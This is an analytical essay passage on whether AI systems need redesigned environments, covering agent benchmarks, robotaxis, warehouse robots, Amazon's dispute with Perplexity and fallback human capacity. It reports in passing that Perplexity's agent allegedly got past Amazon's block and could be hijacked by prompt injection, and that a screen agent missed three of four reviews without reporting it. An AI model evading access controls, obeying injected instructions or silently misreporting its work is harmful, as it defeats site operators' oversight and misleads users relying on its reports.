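Code can leave room for discretion. A program for the late-filing charge could count the days late, waive the charge for short delays, and send longer ones to an official who decides whether they were reasonable. The Danish agreement allows for something similar, since it calls for ministries to consider special residual categories alongside the objective ones.

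### Britain's digital traffic orders

Britain is applying a simpler version of the idea to its roads by publishing the law as structured data instead of a full program. Councils make traffic regulation orders to set speed limits, restrict parking or close roads. Traditionally, these orders are text documents that may describe a place as "the north side, from a point 12 metres east of the junction". A digital order gives the location, hours and affected vehicles in a standard format that navigation companies and automated vehicles can read.

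The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gave ministers the power to require authorities, by regulation, to supply this data. The Department for Transport has been developing a national service to publish the data and testing it with councils and their software suppliers.

A common format makes contradictions easier to find. Software could list every street where two orders set different speed limits, a search that would be very slow across thousands of text documents. Somebody would still have to go and check whether a crew had put up the right sign.

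### AI that reads letters and old records

Much of this redesign rests on the outdated assumption that software can't understand ordinary writing. By early 2025 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was using AI to read the roughly 25,000 letters and emails it receives each day and pick out people who might need help urgently. The senders did not have to choose a category. The AI doesn't decide claims, but it affects how soon an official sees a letter, so a mistake can delay help for somebody in trouble.

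In June 2025 the British government announced Extract, a tool that uses Google's Gemini model to turn old planning documents, including handwritten notes and blurred maps, into digital records. In trials with three councils it took about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. The government planned to offer it to all English councils in 2026.

Extract reduces the work of converting documents into standardised data, but councils still need fixed categories so that other software can search and compare the records. AI can make forms more flexible for the people who fill them in while leaving the database behind them as rigid as before.

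A model also can't recover facts that nobody recorded. The Danish tax administration (Skatteforvaltningen) reported in its *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) that it had introduced machine-learning models across its agencies but still could not collect some debts because the data were poor or the debts might not be legally valid. A model may be able to find a due date in a scanned letter, but if no letter survives, somebody still has to decide how the law should treat the missing date.

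AI could do more for rules that depend on judgement. A model could read the hospital patient's letter, compare it with earlier cases and recommend that the council waive the £50 charge, with an official confirming the decision. That would remove much of the original reason for the 14-day limit. The council would need to check that the model gives the same answer when a fluent writer and a poor one describe the same facts. Even then, applicants would find the outcome harder to predict than under a fixed 14-day limit.

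In a case like Robodebt, AI could help either side gather evidence. Recipients could photograph their old payslips and get a table of earnings by fortnight, or the department could request payroll records from employers and have a model read them before contacting any recipients. The second use would spare people who owe nothing from having to respond, but a department is unlikely to pay for it unless the law requires it to establish the facts first.

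## Does more capable AI still need a redesigned environment?

Software that can read letters removes much of a council's reason for a 14-day limit, and the same argument applies to roads, warehouses and websites. On this view, environment redesign is a temporary aid for weak machines, and organisations will stop paying for it as the machines improve. If so, a city deciding whether to equip its intersections might do better to wait a few years for more capable cars.

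### Robotaxis on ordinary streets

In a 2011 editorial, Floridi credited the progress of driverless vehicles to their surroundings. The editorial names no road that had changed, so the claim is hard to check for that year, though it is easier to check now.

Waymo served 14 American cities in September, after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). These cities built their streets for human drivers and did not rebuild them for Waymo. China did install roadside equipment to send data to vehicles, but only about 4% of its vehicles could use that data in 2025, so the equipment can't explain much of the progress there either.

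Waymo prepares before it opens in a city. Before its planned launch in Germany, it was going to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). A detailed map gives the car the positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in advance, so it has less to work out while driving. Waymo also keeps its cars within a service area and has remote staff who respond when the cars request help.

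The size of a robotaxi service area is a poor measure of what the cars can do, because regulators help set it. Waymo needed California's approval to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026).

Whether Floridi's claim holds today depends on whether a map counts as part of the surroundings. A map doesn't change the street, so pedestrians don't have to adjust to it, and the city would have nothing to remove if Waymo left. If "surroundings" means asphalt, signs and signals, robotaxis are strong evidence that driverless cars no longer need special ones. If the word also covers data about a place, which is closer to Floridi's interest in information, a weaker version of the claim still holds, because Waymo still maps a city before its cars drive there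 alone. A direct test would send the same car along the same streets with and without its map, and count how often it needed help. The closed freeway lanes that led to California's ban suggest that the cars can fail even on a familiar road if its layout changes overnight.

### Agents that use screens made for people

Software offers cleaner evidence because researchers can give an agent the same task many times and check the result automatically. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, consists of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The agent sees screenshots and acts with a mouse and keyboard. Humans score 72.4%.

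Agents have now comfortably passed that score. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, tested them on a representative set of 50 OSWorld tasks, giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. With little reasoning before each action, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% in about 90 seconds per task. At a much higher reasoning setting, it scored 91.6% in 127 seconds and cost $0.71 per task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched that higher score in about the same time for $0.11 per task. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% in August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

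Longer tasks are still slow and expensive. On OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks involve many more steps, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% at a high reasoning setting, but took about 15 minutes and $7.39 per task.

In July, the start-up Steelman Labs argued in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) that larger models and more computing power would not solve this kind of work. It cited a top score of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. That figure counted only fully completed tasks, so comparing it with 75.0% would exaggerate how much agents improved over the summer. The company's complaint about speed and cost has held up better than its forecast.

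Live websites are much harder than either benchmark. *WebRetriever* (2026), published in July, covers 800 of them. Agents running on older models reached the right page in only 21.1% of tasks on average. A small amount of preparation, in the form of written guidance on how to operate each site, raised the average to 29.2%. *WebFovea* (2026) lists a score of 28% for an agent using the newer Kimi K3 model on a part of the benchmark that goes beyond navigation.

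Kimi K3 had matched GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld, although it took 4.4 times as long. Some of the drop to 28% must come from harder tasks and different agent software. But OSWorld also runs on a virtual machine that starts each task in a known state, with no cookie notices or overnight layout changes. A benchmark can itself be an environment that suits AI systems, so a high score on it may overstate what an agent can do elsewhere.

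### Screens and APIs on the same tasks

To find out what an API adds, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change only how the agent acts. The experiments from 2025 are already dated, but they provide a baseline. In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents succeeded on 70.65% of tasks using only the screen, 53.23% using only MCP tools, and 75.12% using both. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that adding tools to screen agents raised accuracy and cut the number of steps for most models. However, *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) notes that even strong models called a tool on just 36.3% of the OSWorld-MCP tasks, although tools were available.

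In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated online shops and gave agents 91 shopping tasks. Agents that browsed the pages completed 57% of the tasks, at an average of $0.52 and 291 seconds each. Agents that used MCP completed 62%, at $0.27 and 62 seconds. The browsing agents read the underlying structure of the page instead of screenshots, so the study tested ordinary web pages more than it tested vision.

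The most careful comparison from 2026, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Some agents could use only the screen, and others only a set of text commands, which work much like an API. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and took 456 seconds on average. The best command agent took 188 seconds but passed only 48.2%, even though it ran on a newer model.

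The command agent did worse mainly because its commands were incomplete and could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the researchers checked. When Zhou and colleagues examined 80 of its failures, they traced almost 94% to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. The screen agent instead failed because it performed steps in the wrong order, stopped too early or could not find the right menu.

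After the researchers supplied the missing commands, the command agent passed 69.3% of tasks, but this is an upper limit because they had used the grading checks to work out what was missing. The experiment still shows that a half-finished redesign can be worse than no redesign.

More recent models lose very little by using a screen instead of an API. In November, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026, *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*) gave versions of Gemini Flash the same operations through either a screen or an API. The tasks included navigating a simulated building and marking objects in a video. The scores differed by at most four points, and the models scored higher with the screen in two of the four tests. Two years earlier, screen agents had lagged far behind.

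This result supports the view that redesign is a temporary aid, but the agents used screens that Aggarwal and Welleck had built for them. It shows that a good agent can click almost as well as it can call an API, but not that it can cope with any screen a company happens to have. Aggarwal and Welleck also compared only scores, and they accept that efficiency may differ.

A small test by Reflex suggests how large that difference can be. *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compares two agents running on the same Claude model, one using an API and the other using the screen. Each had to find a customer, accept that customer's pending reviews and mark an order as delivered. The API agent finished in 20 seconds and read about 12,000 tokens, the small chunks of text or image by which AI companies charge. The screen agent accepted only one of the four reviews because the other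 three were further down the page. It succeeded with a 14-step walkthrough but took about 17 minutes and 551,000 tokens. Reflex's software generates APIs automatically, so the company had a commercial interest in the outcome, and it ran the screen agent only three times on one task.

Better models can narrow this gap by taking fewer steps. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of an older Gemini model from low to medium, it stopped repeating actions that didn't work, took 32.5 steps per task instead of 56, and finished in 268 seconds instead of 492. An agent can also take fewer screenshots by sending several clicks and keystrokes at once, as Aggarwal and Welleck's agent did in batches of up to 16. Reflex argues that better models won't close the gap, because the interface determines the number of steps and every step requires another screenshot. This is partly true, since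 a screen agent still has to open pages that an API agent can skip.

### Why redesign can still pay

Even a machine that can manage without redesign may work faster, more cheaply or more reliably with it. Suppose an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If somebody notices each failure and the agent simply tries again, the average cost of a completed task is

*c* / *p*

In Steiner and colleagues' shops, this comes to about $0.91 for browsing and $0.44 for MCP. An MCP server that cost $20,000 to build and run would pay for itself after a little over 40,000 tasks, which is a modest number for a large retailer but out of reach for a village bookshop.

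Capable, cheap agents weaken the financial case for redesign. If an agent could shop through ordinary pages as cheaply as Gemini 3.8 Flash handles OSWorld tasks, browsing would cost about 12 cents per completed task. Even an API that was free to call would save at most that much, so the same server would need more than 160,000 tasks to pay for itself. Redesign would still make financial sense for businesses with enough volume.

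The formula leaves out speed and unnoticed errors, both of which favour redesign. A customer's agent that takes one minute will get the last concert ticket before one that takes five. Reflex's screen agent missed three reviews and did not report it. An owner who relied on it would have had to check the work or accept the mistakes, and either could cost far more than a second attempt.

### Proteus and the closed floor

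Amazon's Hercules robots stay on a closed floor marked with barcodes, and so does Titan, which can lift twice as much. Proteus needs neither the barcodes nor the closed floor. According to Amazon, it can move freely around a site and uses sensors to avoid obstacles in front of it.

Amazon's warehouse robot Proteus can move freely among people, but its job is narrow. A robotic arm called Cardinal loads parcels into carts, and Proteus takes the carts to the loading dock. Amazon has standardised the load and the destination, so Proteus only has to work out the route.

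Amazon's Shreveport site, opened in 2024, has a closed floor even though Amazon had already developed Proteus, which can recognise people. The site uses Proteus, Hercules and Titan together. This suggests that closed floors do more than make up for robots' inability to recognise people. The likely explanation is that robots can move more goods when they don't have to slow down for anyone, as they do whenever a worker in a vest steps onto the floor. Amazon may also have kept Hercules because it was cheap and familiar. Figures for the cost per load of the two kinds of robot would help decide between these explanations.

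### What humanoid robots do for money

Makers of humanoid robots give them legs, arms and hands so that they can use the stairs, shelves and tools that already suit people. If this works, a warehouse owner could automate an old building without redesigning it.

Factories are shipping many more humanoid robots than before. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that they shipped more than 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that most of the robots are still in laboratories and showrooms.

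Paid industrial work is rare for humanoid robots. Agility Robotics has one of the longest commercial records in the field, but it earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). It had commitments from nine facilities and had three robots at its flagship customer. The founder of LinkerBot, another robotics company, estimated that at most a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025 were doing actual work.

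*The Jobs Humanoid Robots Are Actually Taking in 2026* (Hale, 2026) describes robots with simple jobs, moving totes (plastic storage boxes) and loading parts into machines. Totes come in standard sizes and companies keep them in known places, so these robots benefit from order that other people have already created. Larger plans depend on results that nobody has yet. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed (*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

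The best evidence that more capable AI can do without a redesigned environment comes from private homes. The robot maker Figure sent its humanoids into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Nobody rearranged the homes, so the improvement came entirely from better training. But the robots still failed to complete the task in 44% of trials, and few households would keep a machine that unreliable.

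### How to tell which view is right

Both views predict that machines will improve in places nobody has prepared for them. They disagree about what will happen to the advantage of a prepared place. If E is the ordinary environment and E′ the redesigned one, the advantage for a machine α is

C(α, E′) − C(α, E)

Here C can stand for success, speed or savings. If redesign only helps weak machines, its advantage should shrink towards zero on all three as α improves. If competition keeps rewarding redesign, it may stop improving success but still improve speed or savings enough to justify the work.

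For software, the evidence so far suggests that redesign still helps as AI becomes more capable. In at least one well-matched test, agents that use the screen have nearly caught up with the success rate of agents with direct access. Direct access was faster in every comparison that measured time, but those comparisons used older models. Researchers could settle much of this by rerunning Zhou and colleagues' 440 tasks with each new generation of models and a complete set of commands, and reporting success, time and cost together.

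On roads and in warehouses, the best evidence will come from new sites. If Waymo opened in a new city without mapping it first, or Amazon designed a warehouse with no closed floor, that would suggest that more capable AI needs less redesign. Existing sites are a weaker guide, since a company may keep a closed floor only because removing it would cost too much.

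## Does redesign shift control, and to whom?

A redesign that makes a machine faster or cheaper can also change who controls a place. "Control" is too broad to check against evidence, so it helps to divide it into four powers and compare who held each before and after the redesign.

Setting the standard means deciding what form a road, page or record must take. Granting access means deciding who or what may enter. Seeing the data means being able to read what happened or what instructions a machine received. Drivers, for example, cannot read sign codes that American rules require to be invisible. Deciding exceptions means deciding whether to excuse someone whose case the standard doesn't fit.

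A redesign may shift only one or two of these kinds of control. For example, a council that replaces an official's judgement with a 14-day limit removes the official's power to decide exceptions but leaves access and data much as they were.

### How the American street became a road

In 1900 almost anyone could use an American city street for almost anything. People crossed wherever they liked, children played, and pedlars sold goods from carts. By custom and in the courts, drivers of fast or heavy vehicles were expected to look out for everyone else. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) how cars took over the street between about 1915 and 1930.

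Motor accidents killed more than 200,000 Americans in the 1920s. In cities, many of the dead were pedestrians, often children, and at first newspapers and judges mostly blamed drivers. In 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 miles an hour. The law would have adapted cars to existing streets. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected it.

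Motoring groups also worked to change how people used the street. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. The groups spread the term through safety campaigns. In some of these, Boy Scouts handed cards to people who had crossed in the wrong place. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted traffic rules that largely confined pedestrians to crosswalks. These rules became the basis of a model ordinance, which a national conference convened by the Commerce Department offered to other cities in 1928.

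All four powers moved. A committee with strong motor-industry representation wrote the new standard, which replaced one set by custom. Pedestrians could still enter the roadway, but only at certain places and times. The industry's trade body also gained influence over what the public learned about crashes by offering newspapers a free service that turned reporters' basic facts into finished articles, which tended to blame the pedestrian. Somebody too frail to walk to the next crosswalk had previously needed nobody's permission to cross, but now depended on a police officer's tolerance.

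The new rules also shifted some responsibility to pedestrians. A man hit by a car in the middle of a block had been the victim of a careless driver, but now he was also an offender. Robodebt similarly shifted responsibility to individuals by requiring them to disprove their debts.

Norton puts organised motor interests at the centre of this story, but they had a lot of popular support. Americans had registered about 23 million cars by 1929, and many of the owners wanted faster roads. The change therefore benefited part of the public as well as the industry, while other people lost out, including children too young to drive or vote.

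### Designs and records that settle arguments

The new traffic rules needed police to enforce them. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that a physical design can settle a political question without enforcement. His famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, built under the planner Robert Moses. Drawing on Moses's biographer Robert Caro, Winner wrote that Moses made the bridges too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from places such as Jones Beach.

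The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the example in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). The authorities already barred buses and lorries from the parkways, low bridges were common on parkways elsewhere, and buses could reach the beach by other roads. The evidence for Moses's motive comes largely from what one of his colleagues told Caro. If Joerges is right, the bridges added little to the existing ban.

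Winner's less famous example holds up better, and it is a case of environment redesign. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes in a single pass, and plant breeders produced firmer tomatoes that could survive it. The machines cost more than $50,000 each, so they suited large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and Winner cites an estimate that 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. He did not think anybody had plotted against the workers. The researchers were solving a sensible engineering problem, but the people with the most to lose had no part in choosing that problem.

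The political scientist James Scott made a related argument about records in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Governments simplify what they administer, keeping the details that help distant officials count and tax it. French authorities, for example, used to tax houses by their doors and windows because an assessor could count them from the street. People responded by building houses with fewer openings, which left poor families in darker, stuffier rooms.

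Simple records can also help the people they describe, as Denmark's automatic payment to people on benefits did. Scott's account is therefore most useful as a warning about who chooses the categories. An administrator will notice when a category is hard to process, but may never hear about the problems it causes for the people placed in it.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about who may grant access to an online shop. In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy something. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

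Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that this kind of agent needs nothing special from the site. That is awkward for Amazon, because a shop can close an API to one company's agent but can't close its ordinary pages without losing its customers.

Amazon must be able to recognise a particular agent to keep it out. Browsers send each website a short label (a user-agent string) that names the software. Comet's label did not show that an agent was active, and Amazon says Comet presented itself as Google Chrome.

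In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote that in late 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for customers through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the companies had agreed terms, but that it found Comet's agent there in August 2025. According to the complaint, as PPC Land reports it, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label to do this.

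Amazon's case is partly about safety. Kaba argued that an agent must identify itself so that a shop can monitor it and restrict harmful behaviour, and cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection. Amazon also says the Assistant shops badly because it may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to an upcoming delivery. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon's lawsuit, filed in November 2025, accused Perplexity of trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

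Perplexity replied that customers are entitled to choose a helper. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Perplexity's claim that an agent "works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon." On this view, Amazon objects because an agent ignores advertisements and upselling. Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon had launched its own agents in 2025.

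On 9 March 2026, Amazon won a federal court order that barred Perplexity from using Comet's agent to shop on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The judge had called the decision close. The order went on hold during Perplexity's appeal, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it on 4 August.

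The appeal depended on the meaning of "access". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes a person or company that deliberately accesses a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the customer accesses Amazon with the tool's help. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the customer's computer, not directly with Amazon's. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because the only risk its security expert described that involved a shopping website concerned a different company's site.

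EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

Smith stressed that the ruling was narrow. It covered access under the hacking laws, on the facts presented, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in some other way. According to a footnote, Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

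Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter because Smith had expressly left open what the court would decide on a different record.

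Amazon had already begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

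Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup stating that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". That wording puts some of the responsibility on customers, much as the word "jaywalker" put it on pedestrians, although few customers will have read the conditions and none helped write them.

If Perplexity won, customers would not gain all four powers either. They would choose their own agent, but Perplexity would receive screenshots of their shopping, giving it data that previously only Amazon had. Amazon would still design the pages and decide on refunds and other exceptions.

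Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, since a shop can't stop a hijacked agent that it can't recognise. Its claim to decide alone which agents may enter is weaker, because it sells advertising that agents may ignore and offers competing agents of its own. Legislators could require agents to identify themselves while forbidding large shops from turning them away merely for being rivals.

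### The case for enveloping a machine before trusting it

Robbins offers the best argument that boundaries around a machine give people more control. He takes the idea of enveloping, which Floridi uses to explain why machines succeed, and uses it to decide whether a machine is acceptable. Nobody can say exactly why a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, and a system that had to give reasons people could follow might work less well. Robbins therefore proposes to leave the inner workings alone and restrict the conditions in which the machine operates.

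This requires knowing five things about a machine: its training data, its inputs, its function, its outputs and its boundaries. For example, a doctor can use software that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless without knowing how the software decides. But if the developers trained it mostly on photographs of fair skin, the doctor needs to know that before using it on a patient with dark skin.

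A machine's inputs and outputs have to be judged together. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only output a legal move, and Robbins observes that it would be just as harmless connected to security cameras all over the world. By contrast, a robot that decided which emergency patients to treat first could meet an endless variety of patients, and one misjudgement could kill somebody. Robbins concludes that if nobody can foresee a machine's inputs, its possible outputs must be harmless enough that this doesn't matter.

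Driverless cars fail this test because a car can meet almost anything on a road and its mistakes can be fatal. Robbins argued in 2019 that using such a machine would be unethical if the necessary envelope were too difficult to build.

This now looks too strict for cars. Robbins doubted that anyone could measure whether something like the emergency robot did less harm than people, especially before it was in use. Waymo's cars have since driven enough miles for people to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. But Robbins was right about the difficulty of measuring harm before use, because the company could collect most of that evidence only by putting the cars on public roads.

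The test suits general-purpose agents well. An agent like Comet's can receive any web page as input and click on almost anything, so nobody can list everything it might encounter or do. But its user or developer can restrict its outputs, for instance by not allowing it to make payments.

Boundaries also give regulators more choices. Because Waymo operates within defined areas and types of road, California could bar its cars from freeways and still allow them on ordinary streets. Without a way to restrict where the cars drove, the state could only have allowed or banned them altogether. Employers can similarly use permissions to limit what AI agents do, and logs to check afterwards what they did. The fence around Amazon's Hercules robots is cruder, but it keeps people out of their path.

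Robbins qualifies the argument by noting that an enveloped machine may still do its job badly, or do a job that nobody should give it. People understand how guns work and control each shot, for example, but guns still cause harm by making it easy to kill. The envelope may also be unethical, so Robbins wants people to find out what a machine would need before they let it into society, so that they can reject it if it would require too much.

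### Who can move the boundary

Robbins and the critics of redesign agree more than they seem to. A boundary gives control to whoever can change it, who may not be the person who has to live with it. A fence around the robots makes a warehouse worker safer, but Amazon decides where the fence goes and how fast the worker must pick. Whether the fence counts as oversight therefore depends partly on who is supposed to have that oversight.

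It therefore matters who can change each boundary, and whether the people affected had a say. The table shows both for cases from roads, government, warehouses and software.

| Redesign | Who can change it | What say affected people had |
|---|---|---|
| Wider lane lines in the United States | Federal and state road authorities | Public comment on the federal manual |
| Camera-enforced environmental zones in Denmark | Parliament | Elections and parliamentary debate |
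| Income averaging under Robodebt | The Australian government | No vote in parliament to change the fortnightly test |
| Closed robot floors | Amazon | Little, since Amazon plans its own buildings |
| WebMCP | Browser makers and the group drafting it | Open comment, mostly from specialists |
| Limits on agents in Amazon's store | Amazon, within what the courts allow | Accept the conditions or shop elsewhere |

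People affected by a redesign can have more or less say in it. Cincinnati's voters had a real say in 1923, although the motor interests could afford a much bigger campaign than the petitioners. Amazon customers can shop elsewhere, which is easy if they're buying a phone charger but harder if they depend on Amazon's deliveries. Warehouse workers can leave, but that doesn't help those who stay. Having a say doesn't guarantee a good result, since a majority can vote to make a street worse for pedestrians.

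Still, the two tests settle some cases. A boundary is a strong form of oversight when a public authority can move it after hearing from the people it affects. California's freeway ban fits this description, and Waymo cannot decide for itself to return to the state's freeways. If only the machine's owner can move the boundary, it may still protect people, but only for as long as the owner finds it worthwhile. Amazon, for example, could raise the picking rate at its stations without consulting anyone outside the company.

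### Which redesigns happened quietly?

Changes to roads have mostly been made openly. Congress ordered the American manual's provisions for automated vehicles, China announced its pilot cities, and Britain's parliament passed the law behind digital traffic orders. Pedestrians also lost their old place in the street openly, and Los Angeles adopted its pedestrian rules after years of loud public argument. Floridi's remedy for bad enveloping was awareness, but this assumes that people often fail to notice it, which is mostly wrong for roads.

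The word "quietly" better describes changes in some parts of government. Australia's government openly pursued overpayments but never put the averaging rule into law. Denmark, by contrast, changed its debt-collection rules through parliament, so a debtor who thinks a standard assumption is unfair can at least find out that it exists.

Companies seldom need public approval, and that alone keeps much of what they do quiet. The public learned how many hires Amazon's automation team expected to avoid, but only because someone gave internal documents to a newspaper. Few people outside the industry have probably noticed Wix's llms.txt files.

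If Amazon's account is right, Perplexity also acted quietly, because its agent entered the store under another browser's name. Standards for agents are set somewhere between quietly and openly. Anyone can read the WebMCP draft and comment on it, but few shoppers will ever hear of it, and the companies that maintain agent protocols have staff whose job is to attend the standards meetings.

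## Can people take over when the machine stops?

Switching off a machine is much easier if people can still do its work, as drivers could on California's freeways. People's fallback capacity, or how much of the machine's work they can do, depends on staff, skill, tools, information and time.

The imaginary hospital with delivery robots needs all five. If the robots stop, it needs enough porters on shift, and they have to know how to move an oxygen cylinder safely. They need trolleys and keys. They need to know which ward is waiting for what, and the only record may be in the robots' scheduling software. Finally, the wards have to be able to wait while the porters get started. Having more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Ten porters with two trolleys can move only two loads at a time, and without a delivery list they won't know what to take where.

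### Bainbridge's argument

Automation tends to leave people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

The argument starts with a designer who regards human operators as slow and unreliable. The designer automates as many tasks as possible and leaves the operator with the rest. Those tasks have nothing in common except that the designer couldn't work out how to automate them. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

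Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around its target. After a long period of only watching the machine, an expert may perform like a novice. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

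Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. People learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire the same skills.

Even a skilled person needs time to catch up. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation. Constant watching doesn't solve this, because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

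Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators could run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen.

This argument draws on industrial experience and small experiments. It doesn't show how quickly skills fade or that automation makes a plant more dangerous overall. If failures become rare enough, a plant may be safer even though its operators handle each failure worse. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which reviewed case studies from three fields, found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

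Bainbridge also pointed out that people don't need to take over a process that can shut itself down simply and cheaply. An aircraft in flight can't do that. A driverless taxi seems easier because it can stop and wait for help, though it may block a road while it waits.

### A queue for remote help

An invented example shows how quickly requests for help can pile up. Ten remote assistants look after a fleet of robotaxis, and each can handle 60 requests an hour. Together they can handle 600, which is enough for the usual 500. Then a blackout turns off the traffic lights, and the cars start sending 2,000 requests an hour. If *r* is the number of requests an hour, *n* the number of assistants and *m* the number each can handle, the backlog grows every hour by

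*r* − *n* × *m* = 2,000 − 10 × 60 = 1,400

After one hour, 1,400 requests are waiting. If the assistants answer them in order, a car that joins the queue then will wait two hours and 20 minutes. When the lights come back on and requests return to 500 an hour, the assistants can answer only 100 of the old ones each hour, so they would need 14 hours to clear the backlog from a one-hour blackout.

In practice, many requests would lapse once the lights worked again, and the company would probably take cars off the road. But the queue could also grow faster than the formula predicts, since a car waiting in a junction may block others that need help too. The company would need 34 assistants to keep up with requests during the blackout. On an ordinary day, its ten assistants are idle a sixth of the time, so nothing would suggest a shortage.

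### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a sudden spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

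City officials urged people to stay off the streets. Waymo suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo's account shows there was a backlog but doesn't give the number of requests or assistants, so outsiders can't calculate how many more people the company would have needed.

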